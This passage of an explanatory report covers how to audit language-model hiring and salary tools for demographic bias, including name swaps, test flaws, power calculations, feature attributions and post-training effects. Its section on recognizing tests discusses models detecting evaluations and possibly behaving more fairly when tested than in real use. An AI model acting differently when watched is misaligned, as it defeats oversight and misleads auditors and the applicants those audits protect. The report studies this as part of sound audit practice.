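| Llama, regular | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, regular | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
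| GPT-4o-mini, senior | −0.19 (ns) | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior | +0.45 (ns) | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, senior | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, senior | +0.47 (ns) | +2.85 | +3.32 |

The male wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the male name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in only four. Only the name column directly tests equal treatment, because an employer could argue that a technical lead earns more than a people manager for reasons unrelated to sex. The wording still matters for fairness if real male and female applicants use it differently. Letters of recommendation tend to describe women as warm and men as assertive, according to earlier research that Keita and colleagues cite, so a system that gives higher pay estimates for assertive words would use them as a proxy for sex.

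GPT-4o-mini shows why the split matters. Its male versions got higher salaries overall, but the experiment found no sign that a man's name raised salaries, so removing names would probably not have narrowed the gap. For Llama, removing names would have narrowed the regular recruiter's gap, but more than half of it would have remained.

The two studies together also suggest that a model can favor women in one output and men in another. In Gao and colleagues' test, DeepSeek advanced women 2.12 points more often than men with the same profile. In Keita and colleagues' test, acting as a regular recruiter, it suggested 1.47% more pay under a man's name, title and pronouns, with the wording held fixed. The studies used different résumés and prompts, and possibly different versions of DeepSeek, so they don't prove that a single system would do both. But an employer that uses a model both to choose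 whom to interview and to suggest salaries can't assume that testing the interview decisions is enough to check the salaries.

### What else a name signals

A practical difficulty with these tests is that a name suggests other things besides race, such as social class, age and citizenship. Recruiters who avoided applicants named Lakisha might have done so because they assumed these applicants came from poor backgrounds.

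Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to test whether class explained the results. For each first name, they calculated the share of babies whose mothers had finished high school. Names with a higher share tended to get fewer callbacks in all four groups of race and sex, whereas the class explanation predicts more. None of these correlations was significant. Among the Black women's names, the share ranged from 31% for Latonya to 77% for Aisha, but employers called Latonya back 9.1% of the time and Aisha 2.2%.

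This is reasonable evidence against class as the main explanation, but recruiters act on their impressions of a name, which may differ from what birth records show. Kline and colleagues offer some further evidence against class, as they could not detect any differences in contact rates between first names within each race and sex.

Neither finding necessarily applies to language models. A model may associate a particular name with a celebrity or a fictional character. Models also break text into pieces called tokens, and Keita and colleagues cite research showing that the number of tokens in a name can affect results. They also found that replacing "Ms." with "Mrs.", which suggests marriage as well as gender, significantly changed the salary gap in GPT-3.5 but not in the other models.

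It helps to use many names for each group and report the results for each name. It also helps to include some pairs of applications with two names from the same group. If Emily and Kristen get different decisions as often as Emily and Lakisha do, something other than race is causing the differences.

Club memberships are a second kind of signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided memberships in minority organizations because they feared that these would convey more than race. Kline and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used LGBTQ clubs to signal sexual orientation. They gave other applicants political or academic clubs to separate the effect of the group from the effect of listing any club. For the accounting job, a checker could compare the treasurer of a Black accounting students' association with the treasurer of a general one. Experiments that vary many such details at random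 can also estimate how much each one affects the decision.

A name swap can't detect a preference based on other parts of the application, and deleting names may not remove it either. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from their real applications and had the model score them again. The impact ratios barely changed, and language models could still infer the applicants' race and gender from the remaining text.

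## Checking that the test itself can be trusted

Studies that swap names on applications disagree about which groups language models favor, sometimes for the same model. Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the tests. A test can produce a false gap between groups, for instance by accidentally giving one group weaker résumés, or miss a real gap by using too few applications.

### Does the format decide the result?

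*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants got 0.09 points more than White claimants. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White claimants, and there was no detectable difference between Black and White claimants. The models also divided $10,000 among claimants. Most models split the money equally when the requests differed only in the names, and the average racial gap was $36. When the claimants had different stories, the average gap was $121.

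Lukk suggests that the models recognized the obvious comparisons as tests of bias. Noise could also explain part of the increase. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and random variation makes such an average larger.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the pattern holds in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. For each field they took 12 invented profiles and put 40 different names on each. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications, with ties allowed.

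None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The main test, which Vohra and Ravikiran fixed before collecting data, compared the effect of a Black name when models rated applications with its effect when they ranked them. The two effects differed by 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% range ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so a reversal as large as Lukk's is still possible. As Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge, this test isn't enough to support the argument on its own.

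The ranking test used four kinds of sets. Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models their own earlier requests and asked what each request was for, sometimes with a list of possible answers.

| What differed within a set of four | Sets the models tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the race the name suggests | 100% | 100% | 89% |
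| Only a hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and the quality of the profile | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality of the profile, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The hobby sets are an important control. The models also tied every set in which only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so the ties in the first row don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. A tie is the right answer for applicants with the same qualifications. An obvious side-by-side comparison therefore shows almost nothing about how a model treats applicants who differ in other ways too.

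### An effect of −0.32 that was a dealing error

Vohra and Ravikiran also reran part of the hiring test with reworded instructions. Under one new wording, the way they had assigned names to applications made Black names appear to lower ratings by 0.32 points (95% range −0.42 to −0.22). A real effect of that size would have been by far the largest racial effect in the study.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher deals names in turn to 12 applications, repeating the order White, Black, Hispanic, Asian. Application 1 gets the first name, which is White. It also gets the thirteenth, which is White too because 12 is a multiple of 4. However many names the researcher deals, application 1 never gets a Black name.

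In the real study, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 under the original wording, and those with White names averaged 3.39. The two groups of names were on different applications, so the ratings would have differed whatever the names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect fell to −0.01, with a range of −0.07 to 0.06. In a new run that gave every application the same number of names from each group, the effect was 0.01.

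A checker can catch this error by listing which base résumés each group received and comparing each set's average score under a neutral name. This check is worth repeating for every subsample, including the one left after dropping refusals and unreadable answers.

### Order and format

In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test, the first application in a set gained an average of 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same test was 0.049 standard deviations, though the data aren't sufficient to show that the order effect is really larger. If a checker always listed the White name first, the order alone could create a racial gap bigger than the one Lukk found for Asian claimants.

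To prevent this, the checker rotates the applicants' positions. With two applicants, the checker tests both orders. With four applicants, A to D, four orders are enough to put each applicant in every position once: ABCD, BADC, CDAB and DCBA. If the résumés also differ, each name has to appear on each résumé equally often.

Rotation keeps order from distorting the comparison of names, but the order effect is still a fault in the system. If an employer pastes 50 résumés into one prompt in order of arrival, early applicants may have an advantage. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices shifted further toward the top as the list grew, even though the correct answers were evenly spread. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to submit the same candidates several times in different random orders. Employers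 can also avoid the problem by scoring each applicant separately.

The result of a bias test can also depend on the format of the answer. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to the same ten models. The tests agreed that bias was present, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. When forced to choose, the models tended to favor women, while tests of freely written text found male stereotypes. An employer should therefore test its system in the format it uses, and test again if it switches from scores to rankings.

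### Planting a known disparity

A smoke alarm that stays silent is reassuring only if it goes off when someone holds smoke under it. Similarly, a checker can plant a disparity of known size and see whether the test finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings, in standard deviations:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
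| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The test clearly recovered the two larger planted disparities. Its estimates for the two smaller ones were close to the true values, but their ranges included zero, so a checker who didn't know the disparities had been planted would have reported nothing. The effect Lukk found in rankings, about 0.06 standard deviations, is also too small for this test to detect.

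For the accounting job, the employer could make a copy of its system that subtracts three points from every application with a Black-sounding name, then run the whole test on that copy. If the test shows no gap, it has too few applications near the cut-off or a fault in the analysis. The employer could also test a second copy, with the penalty written as an instruction in the prompt. If only the second copy shows no gap, the parser may be deleting the names, or the model may not be following the instruction.

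The opposite check uses the same-group pairs described in the previous section, which should show no consistent gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this check that compares two samples from the same model.

### How many pairs a one-point gap requires

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80%. In a matched-application test, each pair adds +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between the groups, so the standard error of the callback gap is about √(q/n), where q is the share of discordant pairs and n is the number of pairs. To be significant, the observed gap has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of tests to pass that line, the true gap g has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

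g = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(q/n)

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q/g²

If 6% of pairs are discordant and the employer wants to detect a gap of one percentage point:

n = 7.84 × 0.06/0.01² ≈ 4,700 pairs

This is about twice the 2,300 pairs that give a margin of error of one point. With 2,300 pairs, a true one-point gap would be significant only about half the time. With 300 pairs, the smallest gap the employer could detect with 80% power is four points.

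The number of pairs needed depends heavily on q, so the employer should first run a few hundred pairs to estimate it. Among the models Gao and colleagues tested for racial bias, q ranged from 2.3% to 15.2%, which would require between 1,800 and 11,900 pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that also covers scores and repeated answers. Stata's *power pairedproportions* command does the calculation for pairs of yes-or-no decisions.

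The formula assumes independent pairs. If each base résumé appears in m pairs whose results have a correlation of r, the number of pairs has to increase by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With four pairs per résumé and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so the employer needs about 6,100 pairs. If it instead makes 4,700 pairs from only 20 résumés, the factor is about 24, and those pairs provide less information than 200 independent pairs would. Miller found that allowing for grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test, which asked several questions about each passage.

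### When a null result is reassuring

A result that isn't significant may mean that the gap is tiny or that the test was too small to find it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing to tell these apart. The checker first decides which gaps are too small to matter. The accounting specification allows one percentage point in either direction. The checker then calculates the 90% confidence interval for the gap. If all of it lies between −1 and +1, the data rule out a larger gap in either direction.

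Suppose two employers run the test:

| Pairs | Only the White-sounding name advances | Only the Black-sounding name advances | Gap (points) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 8 | 0.67 | −1.7 to 3.0 |
| 4,700 | 150 | 132 | 0.38 | −0.2 to 0.97 |

Neither gap is significant, but only the second employer can say that its system meets the standard. The first has learned very little.

A gap can also be statistically significant and still be within the bounds. In Gao and colleagues' test, Gemma-4-31B favored Black-sounding names by 0.67 points, with a 95% range of 0.47 to 0.87, which is entirely above zero but within a one-point tolerance. Someone who thinks any preference based on a name is wrong would reject that tolerance, and statistics can't resolve that disagreement.

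Showing equivalence often takes more data than finding a gap. With 6% discordant pairs and no true gap, the employer needs about 5,100 pairs for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. If the true gap is half a percentage point, the employer needs about 14,800.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their bounds from Lukk's results. In hiring, Black names raised ratings by 0.047 points, and the upper end of the 90% range was 0.084, just below Lukk's 0.090. This shows that the effect is smaller than the one Lukk found, but it could still be large enough to matter to an employer.

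The first hiring sample was too small to test rankings, so the researchers added 600 sets after seeing its result. The combined data rule out a difference of more than 0.052 places between Black and White names. This is below the bound of 0.067, but that bound came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, and Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The test therefore doesn't rule out a penalty for Asian applicants in hiring. In lending and triage, the ranking samples were too small to detect an effect of 0.067.

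### Counting every comparison

With 36 comparisons, at least one false alarm is likely even if there are no real differences. Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. It sorts the p-values (the probabilities of getting results at least as extreme by chance) from smallest to largest. It then compares the smallest with 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. If any p-value meets its threshold, the correction accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

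In lending, Black names raised ratings by 0.045 points (95% range 0.016 to 0.074), which implies a p-value of about 0.002. That is slightly too high to be significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons, but it would have passed if Vohra and Ravikiran had corrected only for the 12 that used ratings. Hiring showed an effect of almost the same size, so a small rating advantage for Black names seems more likely than none, and Vohra and Ravikiran allow for this possibility.

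The choice of comparisons can decide whether a result counts as a finding, so a checker should list them all before running the test. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can then apply the correction for multiple comparisons to every pair of models, not just the few pairs someone chose to report.

### Testing the system as the employer uses it

A test result applies to a particular configuration: the model version, the full prompt, the posting, the parser, the settings and the cut-off. Small changes to these can alter the result. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that two coding assistants grading written answers gave higher scores to those labeled as the work of more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from one assistant but not the other. Keita and colleagues cite a hiring experiment in which anti-bias instructions stopped working once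 the prompt included realistic context.

Testers often set the model's temperature to zero to make results repeatable, but Miller advises against this unless the hiring system also runs at zero. Suppose a model says yes to an application 90% of the time under one name and 60% under another. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the likelier answer, so it says yes to both and the 30-point gap disappears. If the probabilities are instead 51% and 49%, it says yes to one and no to the other, even though the difference is trivial.

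Vohra and Ravikiran turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. When they turned it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The ranges for the two figures overlap, so reasoning may not have caused the fall, but an employer whose system uses reasoning before scoring should test it with reasoning turned on.

### Do these nulls conflict with studies that found gaps?

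Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B on 24,024 pairs and found that it advanced applicants with Black-sounding names 1.04 percentage points more often. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the same model, but their yes-or-no hiring test included only 120 applications with Black-sounding names. Changing one decision would move that group's rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the test was too small to confirm or refute a gap of the size Gao and colleagues found.

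Combining the five models helps less than it seems to. The overall callback gap in hiring was −0.2 points, with a narrow 95% range of −0.5 to 0.2. But each group had 600 decisions, so changing a single decision would produce a gap of about that size. Apparently almost none of the 12 profiles were borderline enough for a name to change the decision.

Other studies used different signals and tasks. Keita and colleagues signaled gender with more than a name and found gaps of 1% to 3% in salary estimates. Gaps that small could easily vanish in a whole-number rating from 1 to 5. A test with one neutral job posting would also miss the effects of wording that Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) found in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. Across six smaller models, assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that hinted at excluding people lowered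 those of non-White candidates.

An average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analyzed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts stayed largely the same when the name on the résumé changed, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable without consistently favoring one group.

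Vohra and Ravikiran's study is good evidence that names have no large average effect in these five models with these profiles, but weak evidence about borderline applicants, other signals of identity, or any particular employer's system.

### What recognizing a test implies

If a model treats applicants more fairly when it recognizes a test, the test will make it look fairer than it is in use. Models can often recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. The study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

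Asking a model whether something is a test can also suggest that it is. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered "a test of fairness" as one of several answers, the models chose it for 74% of the sets whose names all came from one group, even though those sets did not test fairness. When the models answered in their own words, they called only 5% of those sets fairness tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model that identifies a test when asked may not have recognized it while responding to the test itself. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers altered models' internal representations of being tested. This changed the models' behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied by model.

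So if a model recognizes a test, that is a reason to distrust a good result, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse in use. Employers can make the test harder to recognize. Submitting one application at a time helps, because the two names never appear together. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models about single applications without suggesting answers, the models never called them fairness tests. An employer can also send realistic test applications through its normal system, mixed in with real ones. Another option is to run both an obvious and a disguised version of the test and, if the gaps differ, give more weight to the disguised one.

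### Reading someone else's audit

- Check that the model version, prompt, settings and cut-off match the system in use.
- Look for proof that both groups had the same applications, in the full sample and in every subsample.
- Find the number of base résumés and how many were near the cut-off.
- If the system compares applicants side by side, check that the auditor rotated their positions and reported the order effect.
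- Ask what size of planted disparity the test recovered.
- For a result of "no bias", look for the smallest detectable gap and an equivalence bound, and ask who chose the bound and when.
- Count all the comparisons the auditor ran, including any added after the first results.
- Ask whether the applications would pass for real ones.

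## Estimating how much weight each criterion carries

Estimating each criterion's weight, which is roughly the number of points it adds to a score, shows what the system rewards and whether, for example, a name counts for more than a certificate. Swapping the name on an application shows only whether the name matters. In a simple model, the checker can read the weights directly. For a complex one, the checker can divide an applicant's score among the items in the application, or submit many invented applicants and estimate the weights from the results.

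### Models simple enough to read

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behavior from its structure alone. A short points formula meets this standard. An employer might score junior accountants like this:

score = 30 + 3 × years of experience (at most 5) + 15 × certificate + 8 × degree − 4 × career gap

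An applicant with three years' experience, a certificate, a degree and no gap gets 62 points and passes a cut-off of 60. The same applicant with a gap gets 58 and fails. The effect of the gap can be calculated without an experiment, and a rejected applicant could check the arithmetic.

Experience has the smallest weight in the formula, but it can contribute as many as 15 points, the same as the certificate. If nearly every applicant has a degree, the degree's 8 points hardly affect who advances. The formula describes the whole system only if the parser records gaps and certificates correctly.

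### A weight of zero on race

The formula has no term for race, so its weight on race is zero. But suppose it adds 5 points for a degree from one of 20 listed colleges, and 40% of White applicants and 10% of Black applicants have such a degree. The bonus then raises White applicants' average score by 1.5 points more than Black applicants' (5 × 0.3).

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes a formula that never uses race from decisions that are statistically unrelated to race. Neither property implies the other, as with equal treatment and equal selection rates.

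To find proxies, Raskutti and colleagues ask whether a feature adds information about the protected attribute beyond what the other features already give. A checker could train a model to predict race from the applications of people who stated it, then remove the college and see whether the predictions get worse. This test can miss proxies that duplicate each other. If applications list both a college and its alumni association, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still gives the same information. The checker should also remove related features together.

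### Dividing one score among its causes

No one can read a language model's billions of numbers in this way. Vendors of complex models often report feature attributions instead, which list how many points each feature contributed to one applicant's score. A widely used method relies on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among the players who earned it.

Suppose a system gives these scores:

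| | No listed college | Listed college |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 50 | 58 |
| Experience | 60 | 76 |

For an applicant with both, experience adds 10 points if the checker adds it first (from 50 to 60) and 18 if the college is already there (from 58 to 76). The college adds 8 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

experience = (10 + 18)/2 = 14

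college = (8 + 16)/2 = 12

The two values add up to 26, the whole difference between 76 and 50. With more features, the method averages over every order in which the features could arrive:

value of feature i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S ranges over every set of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Ten features can form 1,024 sets and 30 can form over a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

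In the example, experience adds 18 points to the scores of graduates of the listed colleges and 10 points to everyone else's. The average, 14, is easy to misread as the number of points experience adds to each applicant's score. Sarpong and Commey list this misreading among the errors they found in published work. Reporting only the average also hides the fact that the system rewards experience almost twice as much in graduates of the listed colleges, which an auditor would want to know.

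A feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when it changes the score. If the applicant with both features scored 52 instead of 76, the college would add 8 points without experience and subtract 8 with it, so its Shapley value would be zero. Yet removing the college would raise this applicant's score from 52 to 60. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that features relevant to a prediction can have a value of zero while irrelevant ones have a nonzero value.

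### Compared with whom?

The values of 14 and 12 come from comparing the applicant with someone who has neither feature. Compared with a rival who has experience but didn't attend a listed college, the same applicant leads by 16 points, all attributed to the college because both people have experience. Compared with a rival who has only the college, the applicant leads by 18 points, all attributed to experience. Each attribution is correct for its own comparison. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that data of this kind rarely has a neutral reference point, so anyone who reports an attribution must state the comparison used.

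It is also unclear what removing a feature from a résumé means. Deleting the education section produces a résumé unlike those applicants send, so the model's output may reveal little about how it evaluates real ones.

Correlated features cause a related problem. Suppose a system gives 60 points to applicants with experience and 50 to everyone else, and ignores all other information. Half the applicants have experience, and exactly those people belong to an accountants' association. The average score is 55, so an experienced applicant is 5 points above it. One version of the Shapley method fills in missing features at random, as if they were unrelated, and gives all 5 points to experience. Another version uses the expected score given the known features. Since membership reveals experience, this version gives 2.5 points each to experience and membership. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining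 Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes the same split for a function that uses only one of two correlated inputs.

The choice of version matters a great deal when the correlated feature is race. The first version gives race zero points whenever the model doesn't use it, so it can't reveal a proxy. The second can give race points solely because of a job-related difference in experience. A vendor's report that race contributed nothing is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor says which version it used.

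Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A vendor can make attributions look harmless without changing the model, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against using Shapley values this way except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. That seems a little too strict for hiring audits, where a large attribution to a college can suggest something to test. But a small attribution is poor evidence that a criterion doesn't matter.

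### Randomized profiles

A checker can get more reliable weights by inventing applicants and choosing each of their traits at random. For the accounting job, separate coin tosses could decide whether a profile has experience, a listed college, a career gap and a woman's name. The system scores every profile, and a regression finds the weights that best fit the scores:

score = b₀ + b₁ × experience + b₂ × college + b₃ × gap + b₄ × woman's name + error

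Because the checker assigned the gaps at random, profiles with and without them are alike on average in every other way, so b₃ estimates the effect of a gap. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under randomization, a feature has no statistical relationship with the outcome if and only if it has no causal effect. These conclusions apply only to the values that the checker tried, so a test with eight-month gaps can't be used to estimate the effect of three-year ones.

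The weights also depend on the mix of profiles. In the earlier example, if half the profiles have a listed college, the weight on experience is 14, the same as its Shapley value. If 90% have one, the weight is 17.2 (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 18). The mix should therefore resemble the employer's real applicants, and the checker should remove impossible combinations, such as ten years' experience for someone who has just left school.

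One set of profiles can test many criteria together. If half the profiles have a trait, the standard error of its weight is about:

2 × spread of scores / √(number of profiles)

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment with 1,600 profiles estimates the effect of every trait in it with a standard error of 0.5 points. Matched pairs measure a single trait more precisely, but each new trait needs its own pairs.

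### A bonus for the group or a better rate for the same qualification

A system can favor a group in two ways. Suppose it gives men 40 points plus 4 for each year of experience. It could give women 43 points plus 4 a year. This is a group effect, because every woman gets the same 3 extra points. Or it could give women 40 points plus 5 a year, so the same qualification adds more to their score. If applicants average three years' experience, women gain 3 points on average either way.

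A test that used only applicants with no experience would find the first kind of favoritism and miss the second. To detect the second, the regression needs another term:

b₅ × (years of experience × woman's name)

Here b₅ would be 1, the extra point that women get for each year. For two yes-or-no traits in a balanced experiment, the standard error of a term like this is twice that of an ordinary weight, so the checker needs four times as many profiles to estimate it with the same precision.

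Race and sex can combine in the same way. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, which used 361,000 résumés with randomized qualifications and names. The team's own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), covers five models from 2023 and 2024. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. On a 100-point scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo's averages relative to White men were +0.38 for Black women, +0.22 for White women and −0.30 for Black men. With equal numbers in each group, a regression with a single weight for race would put that weight at about −0.07 for Black candidates. This would hide Black women's 0.16-point advantage over White women and Black men's larger, 0.30-point disadvantage relative to White men.

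These differences are small, but at a cut-off of 80, the rate of advancing would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women than for White men, and 1.4 points lower for Black men than for White men.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

Randomizing traits breaks the links between them, so the weights alone don't show how much a criterion affects a real group. That also depends on how many people in each group have the trait, as with the listed colleges. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 résumés that keep these links, covering five occupations. They took sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, predicted years of experience from a long-running household study, and drew names from official records. Four language models and four models that also read images scored the résumés from 0 to 100.

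Yu and colleagues then divided the effect of sex or race along different paths, in the manner of the path-specific definitions described earlier:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

They counted education and experience as qualifications, and name and state as proxies. To measure how much sex affects scores through qualifications, they estimated how the average score would change if women had the qualifications they would have had as men, but kept their names and states. This estimate can depend on whether the names change before or after the qualifications, so they averaged over both orders, as the Shapley method does.

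Of 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and protected attribute, 53 showed significant effects through both qualifications and proxies. In six, only the proxies had a detectable effect, and in another six, only the qualifications did. In six cases, direct and indirect effects ran in opposite directions and left no detectable total effect, so comparing average scores would have missed them. With so many combinations tested, some of these rarer patterns may be due to chance.

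The direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found them in 49 of the 80 cases without a profile photo, and concluded that the models had inferred sex or race from the résumé. But those models saw only the résumé, which the researchers had generated from the recorded characteristics. If a model infers sex from a first name, that effect should be counted with the proxies. The analysis merged variables with many categories into broader groups, so it may have missed differences between individual names and counted them as direct effects. It probably separates qualifications from everything else more reliably than it separates direct effects from proxies.

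As with other path-specific measures, the result depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a qualification. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the method on models with a known bias built in, which they have not yet done.

### Weights in 29 language models

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) used randomized profiles to study about two million hiring decisions. For each of 177 US occupations, they generated 100 candidates from public data on the education, experience and skills the job requires. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of past jobs. The researchers made eight versions of each résumé, each with a block of text stating a different combination of gender, race and reported disability status.

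Each of the 29 models compared 400 pairs of candidates per occupation and chose one from each pair. The two candidates always had different underlying profiles, so the regression had to separate the effects of qualifications from those of the stated attributes:

log(chance of choosing i / chance of choosing j) = Σ weight × (i's value − j's value)

The 20 post-trained models had a combined weight of 0.119 for being a woman. Since e^0.119 is 1.13, they selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, which means they would pick the woman about 53% of the time in a choice between two such candidates. They selected Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those who reported no disability. All 20 favored women and 18 favored Black candidates, but the direction of the disability effect varied between models.

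Wang and colleagues compare the advantage for women to an additional year of education, which has a weight of 0.122. A year of work experience has a weight of 0.522, so the same advantage is worth less than three months of experience. Both comparisons are correct, but the first makes the effect sound larger because these models gave education so little weight.

Much of the advantage came from rewarding the same qualifications differently across groups. A one-standard-deviation increase in general skills added 0.19 for a White man without a disability and 0.32 for a comparable woman. Skills also counted more for Black and disabled candidates, by similar amounts. An extra year of experience counted slightly more for women and Black candidates and slightly less for disabled candidates.

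Once the regression includes these differences, the separate group effect for women is close to zero, at −0.008. This doesn't show that the models ignored gender itself, because the figure applies to a candidate with zero years of education and experience, and no such person was in the data.

Wang and colleagues also looked at candidates with no work experience, whose résumés gave no information about general skills. They report additional penalties for women, disabled candidates and Black candidates. For women, the penalty only reduced an existing advantage, from a weight of 0.136 to 0.096. For disabled candidates, the existing penalty grew from 0.072 to 0.121. The change for Black candidates in the 20 models could be due to chance.

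Human employers behaved differently from the models. A review of 169 earlier experiments found that employers gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants, 41% fewer to disabled applicants and 4% more to women. The racial gap clearly runs in opposite directions for employers and models, but the sizes of the gaps are hard to compare because employers could call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one of two. The comparison also depends on which human data is used. Kline and colleagues' data from large US companies imply a racial gap of only about 9%.

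### Before and after post-training

To find out where the preferences came from, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with versions trained only on raw text. The table gives the weights before and after post-training, and converts each into months of work experience.

| Criterion | Weight before | Weight after | Increase in size | Months of experience, before | Months of experience, after |
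|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| One year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% | 12 | 12 |
| One year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 249% | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 235% | 11.3 | 8.9 |
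| General skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 310% | 9.5 | 9.1 |

Post-training increased every weight. Before it, the models chose almost at random, so they couldn't show much bias. Much of the "amplification" in the paper's title therefore comes from the models starting to respond to the résumés at all. Measured in months of experience, the disability penalty shrank, and the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly, by amounts that chance could explain.

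The absolute weights still matter to applicants. After post-training, a woman's chance of being chosen over an equally qualified man rose from 50.6% to 53.2%, and a disabled candidate's chance of being chosen over an equally qualified candidate fell from 49.1% to 47.8%. An employer deciding whether to use a post-trained model should consider these figures, but they don't show that post-training made the models give more weight to disability relative to qualifications.

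### Which causal claims hold up

There is strong evidence that the stated attributes changed the decisions, because the researchers controlled them independently of the qualifications. There is also good evidence that post-training changed the weights, since each pair of models shares an architecture and, in most cases, a name and release. The match is looser for Llama 3.3-70B, which is paired with the raw version of Llama 3.1-70B, and two Qwen models share one partner. The comparison can't isolate which part of post-training was responsible, because "alignment" here covers everything from learning to answer questions to learning to refuse dangerous ones.

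The explanation of why disabled candidates did worse is much weaker. Wang and colleagues examined the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in the study whose training data is fully open. They used a language model to classify the 110,295 examples about safety. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, gender in 5.8%, and race in 5.1%. Examples about how people perceive or treat the group were 22% rarer for disability than for gender and 33% rarer than for race. Examples that advocated equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

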